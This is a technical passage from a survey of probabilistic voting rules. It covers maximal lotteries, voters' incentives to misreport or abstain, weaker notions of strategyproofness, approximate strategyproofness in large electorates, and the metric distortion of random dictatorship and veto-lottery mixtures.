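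In that theorem, a profile records only the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) transfer the result to electorates with a finite number of voters. They assume that copying every voter the same number of times leaves the result unchanged, and that adding one suitable voter can always break a tie between lotteries. They also weaken the continuity condition.

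The theorem still requires infinitely many possible alternatives. With only five possible alternatives, other rules would also satisfy the two conditions, but every lottery they returned would be approximately maximal. It is still unknown whether the assumption about copying voters is necessary.

A second version of the theorem makes it easier to compare maximal lotteries with random dictatorship. Both rules are population-consistent, and under both, adding clones of one alternative doesn't affect the chances of the others. If we also require that Condorcet winners always win, only maximal lotteries remain, apart from a technical condition about irrational probabilities. If we instead require strategyproofness, unanimity and anonymity, only uniform random dictatorship remains. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether a group would rather guarantee honest ballots or the election of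 a Condorcet winner when there is one.

### Lies that pay

Because the rule always elects Condorcet winners, some voters can gain by misreporting their preferences to create a cycle, as in the earlier three-voter argument. That misreport helps the voter only under some of the utility functions that fit their ranking, but other misreports help under all of them.

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* gives an example without ties. Two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. One of the voters who rank b, c, a submits c, a, b instead:

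| Ballot | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (honest) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| c, a, b (false) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

The lie moves 2/5 of the probability from a, the voter's last choice, to c, their second, and leaves the probability of b, their favourite, unchanged. It works because c's probability rises with a's margin over b, which the voter increases from 1 to 3 by ranking a above b.

So ranking an alternative higher can lower its probability. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, and three others rank b, c, a; c, a, b; and c, b, a, respectively. Every margin in the cycle is 1, so each alternative has probability 1/3. If the last voter swaps b and a, a moves up the ballot but its probability falls to 1/5, while c's rises to 3/5. The rule therefore violates both of Gibbard's conditions. It isn't localized, because c's probability changes, and it is perverse, because a's falls. The swap also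 benefits this voter under every utility function, since c is their favourite and both other alternatives become less likely.

When ballots may contain ties, a voter can gain by lying even with only three voters. Let the ballots be a, b, c; c, a, b; and b, ac, where the third voter likes a and c equally. Every maximal lottery gives b no chance. If the third voter instead submits b, c, a, the pairwise votes form a cycle and b wins with probability 1/3. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) uses this example to show that all versions of the rule are open to such lies, including Kreweras's, which depends only on who wins each pairwise vote, not on the margin.

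The same paper shows that these lies never work when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and a lie leads to a lottery that picks something other than x with probability r. Under the honest ballots, x beats every other alternative by at least one vote, so this lottery's expected margin against x is at most −r. After the lie, the lottery is maximal, so its expected margin against x must be at least zero, which means the lie raised the margin by at least r.

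But the liar controls only one ballot, and even a false ballot that ranks every other possible winner above x contributes at most r to the margin. The honest ballot must therefore have contributed zero or less, so the draw is at least as likely to give the liar something worse than x as something better. Some voters would still accept this gamble if they like the better result enough.

The rule is much more vulnerable to manipulation when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that some voter can manipulate it in every profile where each possible ranking appears at least once and every alternative loses to some other one. The voter still needs to know the margins quite well to succeed, and a wrong guess can backfire. In the five-voter example, the false ballot ranks c first, so if c already had enough support, the ballot would make c the certain winner at the expense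 of b.

### Staying away

Voters can also try to influence a result by abstaining. Under maximal lotteries, this is harder to profit from than lying, because abstaining only withdraws a voter's true preferences, while lying can replace them with any others.

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) give a short proof in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*. Let p be the lottery chosen if a group of voters takes part, and q the lottery chosen if the group stays home. With all ballots, p is maximal, so its expected margin against q is at least zero. Without the group's ballots, q is maximal, so the expected margin of p against q is at most zero. The group's ballots account for the difference, so on average at least as many of its members prefer the result drawn from p as prefer the one drawn from q.

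For a single voter, this means that voting, compared with staying home, is at least as likely to lead to a better alternative as to a worse one. Abstaining therefore never produces a lottery that stochastically dominates the one from voting, and no group can abstain in a way that gives each of its members such a gain. By contrast, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every deterministic rule that always elects Condorcet winners sometimes rewards a voter for staying home.

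The guarantee doesn't cover every utility function. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. The maximal lottery then gives each alternative a probability of 1/3. A seventh voter who ranks b, c, a would change the probabilities of a, b and c to 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. This makes both their favourite and their last choice more likely. If they value b at 1, c at 0.9 and a at 0, voting lowers their expected utility from about 0.63 to 0.56.

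Voting also does not always benefit the voter under maximal lotteries, because one more ballot changes nothing if an alternative beats every other one by a large margin. Under uniform random dictatorship, each additional ballot raises the chance that the voter's favourite wins, unless that alternative was already certain to win.

Any scheme that satisfies the group version of the guarantee, always elects Condorcet winners and gives the same result when every voter is copied must return maximal lotteries. A weaker guarantee that only excludes gains by stochastic dominance allows other schemes. One such scheme elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws from all the alternatives with equal probability, but it sometimes elects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other one.

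### How often the rule uses chance

With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, a maximal lottery involves chance only if there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker measured how often this happens in 100,000 random profiles for each combination of 5, 11 or 21 alternatives and 5, 51 or 501 voters. Their model, *impartial anonymous culture*, ignores who cast which ballot and makes all the remaining profiles equally likely. With 501 voters, the number of alternatives that had a chance of winning was:

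| Alternatives | One | Three | Five | Seven or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% | none | 1.5 |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.2 |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% | 2.9 |

With five voters, the rule involved chance less often, electing one alternative with certainty in 80%, 58% and 42% of profiles, respectively. Random dictatorship involves chance unless all voters have the same favourite. With 501 voters under this model, practically every one of the 21 alternatives is somebody's favourite, so nearly all of them would have a chance of winning.

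The researchers also tested every possible lie in smaller elections, with three to six alternatives and up to 29 voters, using 2,000 profiles for each combination of alternatives and voters. As the number of voters grew, the share of profiles in which some lie would have benefited a voter under every utility function quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner. With five alternatives, about a quarter of profiles have no Condorcet winner.

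These figures probably overstate both problems. Voters' rankings in the model have no common structure, but real voters often judge alternatives by similar criteria, which makes cycles rarer. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite a review by William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles occur but are probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their distance from the alternatives, in which 98% of profiles with three alternatives and 59% of those with 50 had a Condorcet winner.

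The rule is less random when it uses the size of the margins as well as their direction. Suppose 49 voters rank c > a > b, 48 rank a > b > c, and 3 rank b > c > a. Kreweras's version, which uses only the direction, chooses each alternative with probability 1/3, even though 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. The version that uses the size of the margins chooses c with probability 94%, b with 4% and a with 2%. It is also the only version that is always SD-efficient, but Kreweras's version is harder to manipulate in large electorates because a single ballot rarely changes who wins a pairwise vote.

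### Objections

A single vote can change the lottery a lot. In the nine-voter cycle, a beats b by only one vote. If one of the voters who rank c, a, b swaps a and b, then b becomes the Condorcet winner and its chance jumps from 5/9 to 1. With two alternatives, an alternative's chance jumps from 0 to 1 as its support passes one half, just as it does under ordinary majority rule, so anyone who accepts majority rule for two alternatives has already accepted this jump. Under random dictatorship, the chance rises in proportion to support. Fishburn and Gehrlein compared majority rule with random dictatorship for two alternatives in 1977 and found that majority rule leaves voters more satisfied on average.

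Another objection is that adding an alternative can raise an existing one's chance of winning. If the nine voters choose only between a and b, a wins for certain by five votes to four. Adding c raises b's chance from 0 to 5/9, although no voter's preference between a and b has changed. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, call a rule *regular* if adding an alternative never raises the chance of an existing one, and show that random dictatorship is regular.

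However, no rule that follows the majority between two alternatives can be regular. In the cycle, b would lose to a if they were the only two, so regularity would require that b still have no chance after c joins. For the same reason, c would have no chance because it loses to b, and a would have none because it loses to c, so no alternative could win. Still, when maximal lotteries are unique, adding an alternative changes the others' chances only if the new one has a chance of winning.

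Some people object to choosing a winner by chance at all. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover thought in 1992 that nothing could be fairer than this use of a lottery, but they doubted that society would accept it and wanted to consult the public first. The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen recommended the rule for practical use in 2010. One reply to the objection is that the draw can't produce an absurd winner. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that, if voters' dissatisfaction is their distance from the winner, every alternative the lottery could select has a total distance from the voters of less than 8.124 times the lowest possible. This guarantee is weak, but random dictatorship has no such limit, since it can elect the favourite of a single distant voter.

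A group may also want more randomness than maximal lotteries provide. If 51 of 100 voters always prefer a and 49 always prefer b, the rule elects a every time. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) notes that it therefore fails *fair welfare share*, which guarantees each of n voters at least 1/n of the highest expected utility they could get. This matters most when the group uses the lottery to divide time or money. A radio station that followed a maximal lottery would play only the majority's music, while random dictatorship would give the minority 49% of the airtime.

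## Weaker definitions of strategyproofness

Maximal lotteries elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, but they fail even weak strategyproofness, which forbids only lies that raise the voter's expected utility under every utility function consistent with their ranking. When rankings are strict, some other schemes are weakly strategyproof and also elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The simplest is the *Condorcet rule*, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks an alternative uniformly at random.

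Voters can still lie to create a cycle and replace the Condorcet winner with this draw, as in the earlier three-voter example. Gibbard's definition counts such a lie as a manipulation. The weak definition doesn't, because the lie hurts voters who care mostly about avoiding their last choice.

### Schemes based on scores

The Condorcet rule is wasteful when there is no Condorcet winner, because it gives even dominated alternatives a chance. Brandt and Lederer construct better schemes by giving each alternative a score and making its probability proportional to that score. When a voter moves y up past x, the scores must meet three conditions:

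- No other alternative's score changes.
- The score of y doesn't fall.
- Either both x's and y's scores change or neither does.

The first two conditions are Gibbard's, applied to scores instead of probabilities. In a scheme that is strategyproof in the strong sense, y must also gain exactly what x loses. Without that requirement, a swap can change the total score and therefore every alternative's probability.

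One such scheme works as follows:

1. If there is a Condorcet winner, elect it.
2. Otherwise, give each alternative one point for each alternative it beats by majority and half a point for each tie.
3. Raise each score to the power k.
4. Draw the winner with probabilities proportional to the results.

Suppose three voters have the rankings a, d, b, c; b, c, a, d; and c, a, d, b. There is no Condorcet winner, since a and c each beat two other alternatives and b and d each beat one. Every voter prefers a to d, so an ex post efficient scheme would give d probability zero.

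| Power k | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 49.95% | 0.05% | 49.95% | 0.05% |

An alternative that dominates another always scores at least one point higher, so a large enough k keeps every dominated alternative's chance of being chosen below any given limit. Under strong strategyproofness, by contrast, a scheme can't guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance.

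The proof of weak strategyproofness is short when all scores are positive and there is no Condorcet winner before or after the lie. A false ballot can only move the voter's favourite down and their last choice up, so it never raises the favourite's score or lowers the last choice's. If the lie raises the total score, the favourite's probability falls. If it lowers the total, the last choice's probability rises. If the total stays the same but the lottery changes, Brandt and Lederer prove that, among the alternatives whose scores change, the one the voter truly ranks highest loses score, so the voter is less likely to get that alternative or a better one. In all three cases, the lie lowers the voter's expected utility for some utility function consistent with their true ranking.

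However, requiring only one such utility function may give very little protection. A scheme that chooses each alternative with probability proportional to the tenth power of its number of first places is ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof. In the earlier nine-voter election, a and b have four first places each, and the ninth voter ranks c over b over a. Honest voting gives c a chance of about one in 2.1 million and leaves a and b with almost exactly 1/2 each. If the ninth voter puts b first, b's chance rises to 90% and c's falls to zero.

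The lie very slightly reduces the voter's chance of getting their favourite, so it isn't a manipulation in the weak sense. Yet if a is worth 0 and c is worth 1, the lie raises the expected utility of any voter who values b at more than about 0.0000012. A scheme can therefore be weakly strategyproof even though practically every voter in that position would lie.

### Even draws and ties

The schemes with high powers almost combine ex post efficiency with electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof scheme achieves both exactly. They prove this for even-chance schemes, which choose each alternative on a shortlist with equal probability, when there are at least five alternatives and the number of voters is odd and at least five.

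With five voters, the proof ends with these ballots:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | b, e, d, c, a |
| 2 | a, b, c, e, d |
| 3 (honest) | e, d, c, a, b |
| 3 (false) | d, a, e, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, e, d |
| 5 | e, d, a, b, c |

If voter 3 is honest, d can't win because everyone prefers e to d, whereas if voter 3 lies, c can't win because everyone reports preferring b to c. Earlier steps of the proof show that the other four alternatives must be on the shortlist in both cases. By lying, voter 3 therefore replaces a 1/4 chance of c with a 1/4 chance of d, which they like better. Even-chance schemes can avoid the conflict when there are at most four alternatives or at most four voters.

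A second theorem shows that with five or more alternatives, no neutral scheme that uses only majority margins is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient. Most known rules that elect every Condorcet winner use only these margins, so a counterexample to the conjecture would have to use other information from the ballots.

Weak strategyproofness is much harder to achieve when voters can rank alternatives equally. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, a third ranks c, a, b, and a fourth ranks b first and likes a and c equally. Alternative a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by three votes to one and c by two to one. If the fourth voter pretends to prefer c to a, then a and c tie, no alternative beats both others, and the Condorcet rule picks one of the three uniformly at random. This raises the probability of b from 0 to 1/3. Since the fourth voter prefers b to both a and c, they gain under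 every utility function consistent with their preferences.

Brandt proved in 2015 that no weakly strategyproof scheme elects every Condorcet winner when ballots may contain ties. The earlier impossibility theorems for SD-efficient schemes and even-chance schemes also assume only weak strategyproofness. Random serial dictatorship can still be used, but it is already strongly strategyproof, so the weaker definition adds little here.

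### Voters with a clear favourite

A designer can choose which voters the definition covers, rather than ignore a lie because one conceivable voter would lose by it. Lederer calls a scheme *U-strategyproof* if no voter whose utility function belongs to a chosen set U can gain by lying. If U contains every utility function, this is Gibbard's definition.

The earlier scheme that tolerates one dissenter can be extended to tolerate k. It elects an alternative for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. Write u(1) for a voter's utility from their first choice, u(2) for their second and u(m) for their last. The voter has the strongest incentive to misreport when an alternative x is one ballot short of certain victory. Suppose x is the voter's second choice and the k other voters who don't rank x first all rank the voter's last choice first.

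An honest ballot gives the voter's favourite a chance of 1/n and their last choice a chance of k/n. Putting x first makes x certain. The voter gives up a 1/n chance of something better than x to remove a k/n chance of the worst result. Honesty is therefore best if

u(1) − u(2) ≥ k · [u(2) − u(m)].

Lederer proves that this condition is enough at every profile. A voter with utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0 can't gain by misreporting for k up to 4, because 0.8 ≥ 4 · 0.2. For a voter with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, this holds only for k = 0, which is uniform random dictatorship. Since n cancels out of the condition, a larger electorate doesn't relax it. With k = 4, an alternative is certain to win only if at least 96 of 100 voters rank it first, or 999,996 of a million.

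Another scheme elects an alternative for certain if more than half the voters rank it first, and otherwise draws with equal probability from all the alternatives that somebody ranks first. Voters can't gain by lying if their second choice is worth no more to them than the average of all the alternatives. With three alternatives, this is the same restriction as k = 1 in the previous scheme, so guaranteeing that a majority's first choice wins requires no stronger restriction. But if 49 voters rank a first, 49 rank b first and 2 rank c first, each alternative has a 1/3 chance of winning.

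The condition also becomes demanding when there are many alternatives. If a voter's utilities for ten alternatives fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, the second choice is worth about 0.89 and the average is 0.5. Brandt and Lederer's results show that this scheme is also weakly strategyproof, but this is again a much weaker guarantee for such a voter.

Lederer shows that schemes that use only the positions of alternatives on the ballots have limited room for improvement. With three alternatives, no such scheme can always elect an alternative that all but one of the voters rank first and also protect voters whose second choice is worth more than the average of their best and worst. Schemes that use more information can do better. A computer search found one for four voters that always elects an alternative that three of them rank first, and that protects voters whose second choice is worth between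 1/3 and 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Electing every Condorcet winner is harder. The earlier results on cycles leave only one known exception, which is when there are three alternatives and voters value their second choice exactly halfway between their first and last. The Condorcet rule is strategyproof for these voters. They value an equal draw as much as their second choice, so they could gain only by making their favourite the Condorcet winner or by stopping their last choice from being one. An honest ballot already does as much as one ballot can towards both. Lederer proves that any other scheme that elects every Condorcet winner and is strategyproof for these voters must agree with the Condorcet rule whenever there are no pairwise ties.

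At the opposite extreme from voters with a clear favourite are those who are nearly indifferent between their top two. Suppose an ex post efficient scheme must protect voters for whom

u(1) − u(2) ≤ (ε/2) · [u(2) − u(3)].

Then it can't guarantee a probability of ℓ/n + ε to every alternative that ℓ voters rank first. Random dictatorship already guarantees ℓ/n. With ε = 0.02, this gives the earlier limit of 97% for an alternative that 95 of 100 voters rank first. The possible improvement on random dictatorship shrinks to zero as the first gap does.

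Lederer adds that just two kinds of voters are enough to prove the random dictatorship theorem: those who care almost only about their favourite, and those who barely distinguish their top two but like everything else far less. Requiring strategyproofness for only one kind allows other schemes. A designer would therefore need to know that no voters are nearly indifferent between their top two, and can't learn this from the rankings on the ballots.

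### Voters who compare one draw with another

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* drops expected utility and assumes that voters prefer the lottery that is more likely to give them the better result. Any two lotteries can be compared this way, so strategyproofness doesn't need separate strong and weak definitions. The resulting definition is stricter than the weak one and less strict than Gibbard's.

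The comparisons don't always form a consistent ranking. For example, a voter who ranks a, b, c, d is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or d, and between that gamble and an even chance of b or c, but prefers b for certain to the even chance of b or c.

With at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters, at least five, no scheme that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists is strategyproof in this sense. The proof uses only two kinds of lies: those that lead to a lottery that dominates the honest one, and those where either the honest or the false ballot makes one alternative certain to win. Such a scheme can prevent profitable lies of either kind, but not both. The Condorcet rule prevents the first kind, and maximal lotteries prevent the second, given a mild condition on how the scheme chooses when several lotteries are maximal.

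Comparing draws also makes efficiency more demanding, so uniform random dictatorship is no longer efficient. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c, and one ranks c, a, b. Random dictatorship chooses a with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each. The first three voters prefer a for certain. The other two are indifferent, because the draw is as likely to produce something better than a as something worse. Choosing a for certain is therefore an improvement.

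With three alternatives, the Condorcet rule again works for an odd number of voters. An equal draw among all three is as likely to give a voter something better than their second choice as something worse, so they like the draw and their second choice equally. The same is true under expected utility for voters who value their second choice exactly halfway between their first and last. The exception to Gibbard's conclusion is therefore as narrow here as it was with expected utility, and it disappears with four alternatives.

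If a Condorcet winner is certain to exist, even strong strategyproofness allows more schemes. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with an odd number of voters, the strategyproof schemes that can elect each alternative for certain are exactly the mixtures of random dictatorship with the Condorcet rule. With an even number, the result needs a fixed order for breaking majority ties. But the assumption must hold for false ballots as well as honest ones. Evidence that voters' true preferences rarely form cycles isn't enough, because a voter may be able to create a cycle by lying, and the results don't cover such lies. Allowing just one additional profile can leave only random dictatorships.

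### Limiting the gain from a lie

The definitions so far count a gain however small it is. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, instead call a scheme *ε-strategyproof* if no lie raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. They turn any deterministic rule into such a scheme by adding noise:

1. For each alternative, count the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for the original rule to elect it. The current winner's count is zero.
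2. Give each alternative a weight of 1 minus ξ times its count, or zero if this is negative, where ξ = ε/[m(m + 1 + ε)].
3. Draw the winner with probabilities proportional to the weights.

One ballot can change each count by at most one, so it has little effect on the lottery. With three alternatives and ε = 0.001, an alternative has no chance of winning if it would need more than about 12,000 changed ballots. Under plurality, each changed ballot can reduce a lead by two votes, so a lead of about 24,000 makes victory certain. In an electorate of 100 million, that is a margin of only 0.024%. If a leads b by 10,000 votes and c is far behind, a wins with probability 63% and b with probability 37%.

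In small groups, the same guarantee makes the scheme much less likely to elect the voters' favorite. If all 1,000 voters in a group rank a first, changing about 500 ballots would be enough to elect b or c, so the weights of b and c remain close to 1. The scheme therefore elects a only 34% of the time, hardly more often than picking a winner at random would.

Groups of voters can also gain by coordinating their lies. To limit the combined gain of t voters to ε, the scheme must allow a number of changed ballots proportional to t². For groups of 100 in the same national election, Birrell and Pass's formula gives about 120 million ballots, more than the whole electorate.

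Some noise near a tie is unavoidable. Suppose a scheme elected the plurality winner with probability at least 90% at every profile. In the nine-voter election, where a wins ties, the ninth voter could raise b's chance from at most 10% to at least 90% by ranking b first instead of c. If they value c at 1, b at 0.9 and a at 0, their expected utility is at most 0.1 if they vote honestly and at least 0.81 if they lie.

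Birrell and Pass also state that if ε is below 1/(nm³), only mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes qualify. This is too strong. With three voters and three alternatives, the limit is 1/81, and a scheme that draws a ballot 99% of the time and uses plurality otherwise is a counterexample. Voters can gain by lying only when plurality is used, so nobody gains more than 0.01, which is less than 1/81.

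This scheme is unanimous and anonymous, so the only such mixture it could be is uniform random dictatorship. But an alternative with two of the three first places wins with probability 0.67 instead of 2/3. The published proof considers only voters whose utilities fall in equal steps, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires strategyproofness for all utility functions. Still, the counterexample is 99% random dictatorship, so it gives no reason to expect an attractive scheme below the limit.

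### Large electorates

Birrell and Pass's limit applies even to a voter who knows every other ballot. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2017) consider participants who know only the probability of each report and treat the other reports as independent draws from that distribution. A rule is *strategyproof in the large* if, for every distribution that gives each possible report a positive probability and every ε > 0, honesty comes within ε of the best possible result once there are enough participants.

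Plurality passes this test, although a single vote can decide an exact tie. Suppose a voter ranks c over b over a and expects about 20% of the others to vote for c. If a wins ties, voting for b instead of c helps when the others leave a and b exactly level. The chance of this is approximately:

| Voters | a and b expected to get 40% each | a expected to get 41%, b 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
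| 10,000 | 0.45% | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.045% | practically zero |

The expected gain from the lie is at most this chance times the difference between the voter's utilities for b and a. The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the race is expected to be level, and exponentially if one side is expected to be ahead.

The criterion excludes very few voting rules, because under most familiar rules a single ballot rarely matters in a large electorate. It is more informative about markets and assignment problems, where people's own reports still affect what they get however many others take part. For example, the probabilistic serial rule satisfies the criterion, but the Boston mechanism, which fills each school first with students who rank it first, does not. Azevedo and Budish observe that the rules with documented manipulation problems in large markets fail the criterion.

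They also describe a course allocation system at the Wharton School that passes the test without being strategyproof. Its training manual told students not to think strategically, since one student among 1,600 couldn't influence course prices.

In voting, uncertainty about the other ballots achieves little unless the definition also allows small gains from lying. If honesty must be exactly optimal for every belief of this kind, McLennan's theorem leaves only random dictatorship among anonymous and ex post efficient schemes. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) shows that allowing small violations of a very weak unanimity condition still leaves only schemes close to random dictatorship. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* points out that a less careful proof would let the distance from random dictatorship grow with the number of voters, n, and so couldn't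 exclude a very different scheme whose violations were as small as 1/n.

Birrell and Pass give several reasons to expect voters to be honest when they would gain little by lying. People may dislike lying, finding a profitable lie may take effort, and cautious voters may not risk one when they are unsure how others will vote. These reasons are convincing when a lie requires detailed information. For instance, a voter who wants to create a cycle that replaces a Condorcet winner's victory with a favourable lottery needs to know several majority margins and could easily make things worse.

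They are less convincing when a voter needs only an opinion poll to vote tactically. In the plurality example, voting for b has little chance of changing the result, but voting for c has far less. The gain from lying is small, but it is almost the entire benefit of casting a ballot, and lying takes no more effort than voting honestly. Many people voted tactically in the United Kingdom's 2019 general election even though their constituencies had tens of thousands of voters, which made the gain small.

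The incentive to be honest is also tiny under a strategyproof scheme. With 10,000 voters, someone who lies under uniform random dictatorship swaps a 1/10,000 chance of their favourite winning for the same chance of another alternative winning. But this swap is a loss whatever the polls predict, so a voter who wants their ballot to count has no reason to look for a lie that would help.

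## What strategyproofness costs in welfare

Researchers can judge a voting rule by how well off it leaves the voters. They assume that each voter has a utility or a cost for every alternative, but that the rule uses only the voters' rankings. The rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the expected total under the rule and the best possible total, over all profiles and all utilities or costs that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always picks the best alternative. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006.

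A strategyproof scheme can lose welfare for three reasons. Rankings don't show how strongly voters feel, so a rule can pick the wrong alternative even if everyone is honest. Strategyproofness also excludes many schemes that make better use of the rankings. And distortion averages over the random draw, so a scheme with low distortion can still occasionally produce a terrible result.

### Voters on a map

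In the *metric model*, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest. The space could be a town choosing a site for a library, or a range of political opinions. The rule receives only the rankings, not the positions of the points. An alternative's cost is its total distance from the voters.

Suppose one voter prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and the two alternatives are a distance of 2 apart. If a deterministic rule picks a, the first voter may be halfway between a and b, and the second may be at b. The voters' total distance to a is then 3, compared with 1 to b. If the rule picks b, the mirror-image positions give the same ratio, so no deterministic rule has a distortion below 3. Choosing by a fair coin flip gives an expected total distance of 2 in both cases. Any other lottery does worse in one of them, so no randomized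 rule has a distortion below 2.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a deterministic rule that achieves a distortion of 3. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found one in 2020.

### Random dictatorship stays below 3

Uniform random dictatorship does slightly better than the best deterministic rule. The proof uses only the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Let o be the best alternative, xᵢ voter i's distance from o, and X the sum of these distances.

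Suppose the draw selects voter i, whose favourite is f. Voter i is at least as close to f as to o, so f and o are at most 2xᵢ apart. Any other voter j is then at most xⱼ + 2xᵢ from f, and voter i is at most xᵢ from it. The total cost of f is therefore at most X + 2(n − 1)xᵢ. On average over the n equally likely voters, xᵢ is X/n, so the expected cost is at most

X + 2(n − 1) · X/n = (3 − 2/n) · X.

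*Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) shows that this bound is tight. In one example, an alternative z is at the centre of a star with ten arms. Each arm has one voter at distance 1 from z, and that voter's private favourite is 1 further out. Voters break the tie in favour of the private alternative, or stand very slightly closer to it. The voters' total distance to z is 10. Their total distance to any private favourite is 28, because its owner is 1 away and the other nine voters are each 3 away. Random dictatorship always picks a private favourite, so its total distance is 3 − 2/10 = 2.8 times the optimum.

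The bound improves if voters have clear favourites. If each voter's favourite is at most α times as far away as their second choice, the distortion is at most 2 + α − 2/n. If the favourite is at most half as far away, this is below 2.5.

### The exact price of honesty

No strategyproof scheme does better than random dictatorship in this model. A scheme with finite distortion must be unanimous, because voters who all rank x first could all be located at x. Their distance to x would then be zero, so any chance of choosing a more distant alternative would make the distortion infinite. With at least three alternatives, every unanimous and strategyproof scheme is a random dictatorship.

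Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be optimal under every utility function, and every utility function is possible when the positions of voters and alternatives are unknown. If every distance between a voter and an alternative is between 1 and 3, the triangle inequality doesn't restrict these distances any further.

It remains to find the best weights for the voters. At least one voter has a weight w of 1/n or more. Put this voter halfway between o and their favourite f, at distance 1 from each, and everyone else at o. Then o costs 1 and f costs 2n − 1, so the expected cost is

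(1 − w) · 1 + w · (2n − 1) = 1 + 2(n − 1)w,

which is at least 3 − 2/n. The best distortion of any strategyproof scheme is therefore exactly 3 − 2/n.

Without randomization, a strategyproof rule gives one voter a weight of 1, and its distortion is 2n − 1 for n voters. With 100 voters, randomizing lowers the distortion from 199 to 2.98.

Rules that voters can manipulate have even lower distortion, at least if voters are honest anyway. The best such rule found so far has a distortion of at most 2.1248, and *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021) proves that no rule based on rankings can guarantee less than 2.1126. So in a large electorate, using only rankings raises the worst-case distortion from 1, the optimum, to about 2.12, and requiring strategyproofness raises it by another 41% or 42%, to 3.

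### When the map is public

*Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) also states that no truthful randomized rule can achieve a distortion below 3, and credits this result to Feldman, Fiat and Golomb's *On Voting and Facility Location* (2015). But they proved it only for ballots that name a single alternative, and in their model the rule knows where the alternatives are. Publicly known locations limit the preferences that voters can have, so the random dictatorship theorem does not apply.

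If voters submit rankings and the map is a plane, Feldman and colleagues show only that the lowest distortion a strategyproof rule can guarantee is between 7/3 and 3. To prove the lower bound, they place a, b and c at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. Three voters submit the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. At least one alternative, say c, must win with probability at least 1/3. If the first and third voters swap a and b, strategyproofness keeps c's probability the same. The new rankings are consistent with two voters being at b and the third halfway between b and c. The total distance from the voters is then 1 for b and 5 for c, so the expected total distance is at least 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 5 = 7/3, compared with a minimum of 1.

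When voters and alternatives lie on a line, requiring strategyproofness doesn't raise the lowest achievable distortion. Feldman and colleagues' *spike mechanism* sorts the ballots by the position of the alternative each one names, then draws one at random, with higher chances near the middle. Suppose 10,000 voters choose among four alternatives, which get 2,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,000 votes from left to right. Their chances of winning are then 12.5%, 20.8%, 45.2% and 21.4%. Lying doesn't help because each place in the order has a fixed chance of being drawn, and a voter who lies can only move the vote at any given place farther from themselves. The mechanism's distortion is 2, the lowest possible for any rule based on rankings, even on a line.

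### How to beat 3

When the map is unknown, rules that always choose some voter's favourite can't guarantee a distortion below 3, as the star example shows. Rules that use only the results of pairwise votes, including maximal lotteries, can't either. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) combined the two approaches to reduce the distortion to about 2.753.

That record lasted until August 2026, when Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently reached 5/2 with a simpler rule. It tosses a fair coin and draws the winner either from a maximal lottery or from a *veto lottery*, which works as follows:

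1. Each alternative starts with a score equal to its share of first places.
2. Every voter continuously lowers the score of their least favourite among the alternatives that still have a positive score.
3. When no score is left, each alternative's chance is proportional to its average score over the whole process.

In the earlier nine-voter cycle, two voters rank a, b, c, four rank b, c, a, and three rank c, a, b. Here a starts with the fewest first places and gets the most vetoes, so it runs out of score first, followed by c. The rules give these probabilities:

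| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Veto lottery | 11% | 54% | 35% |
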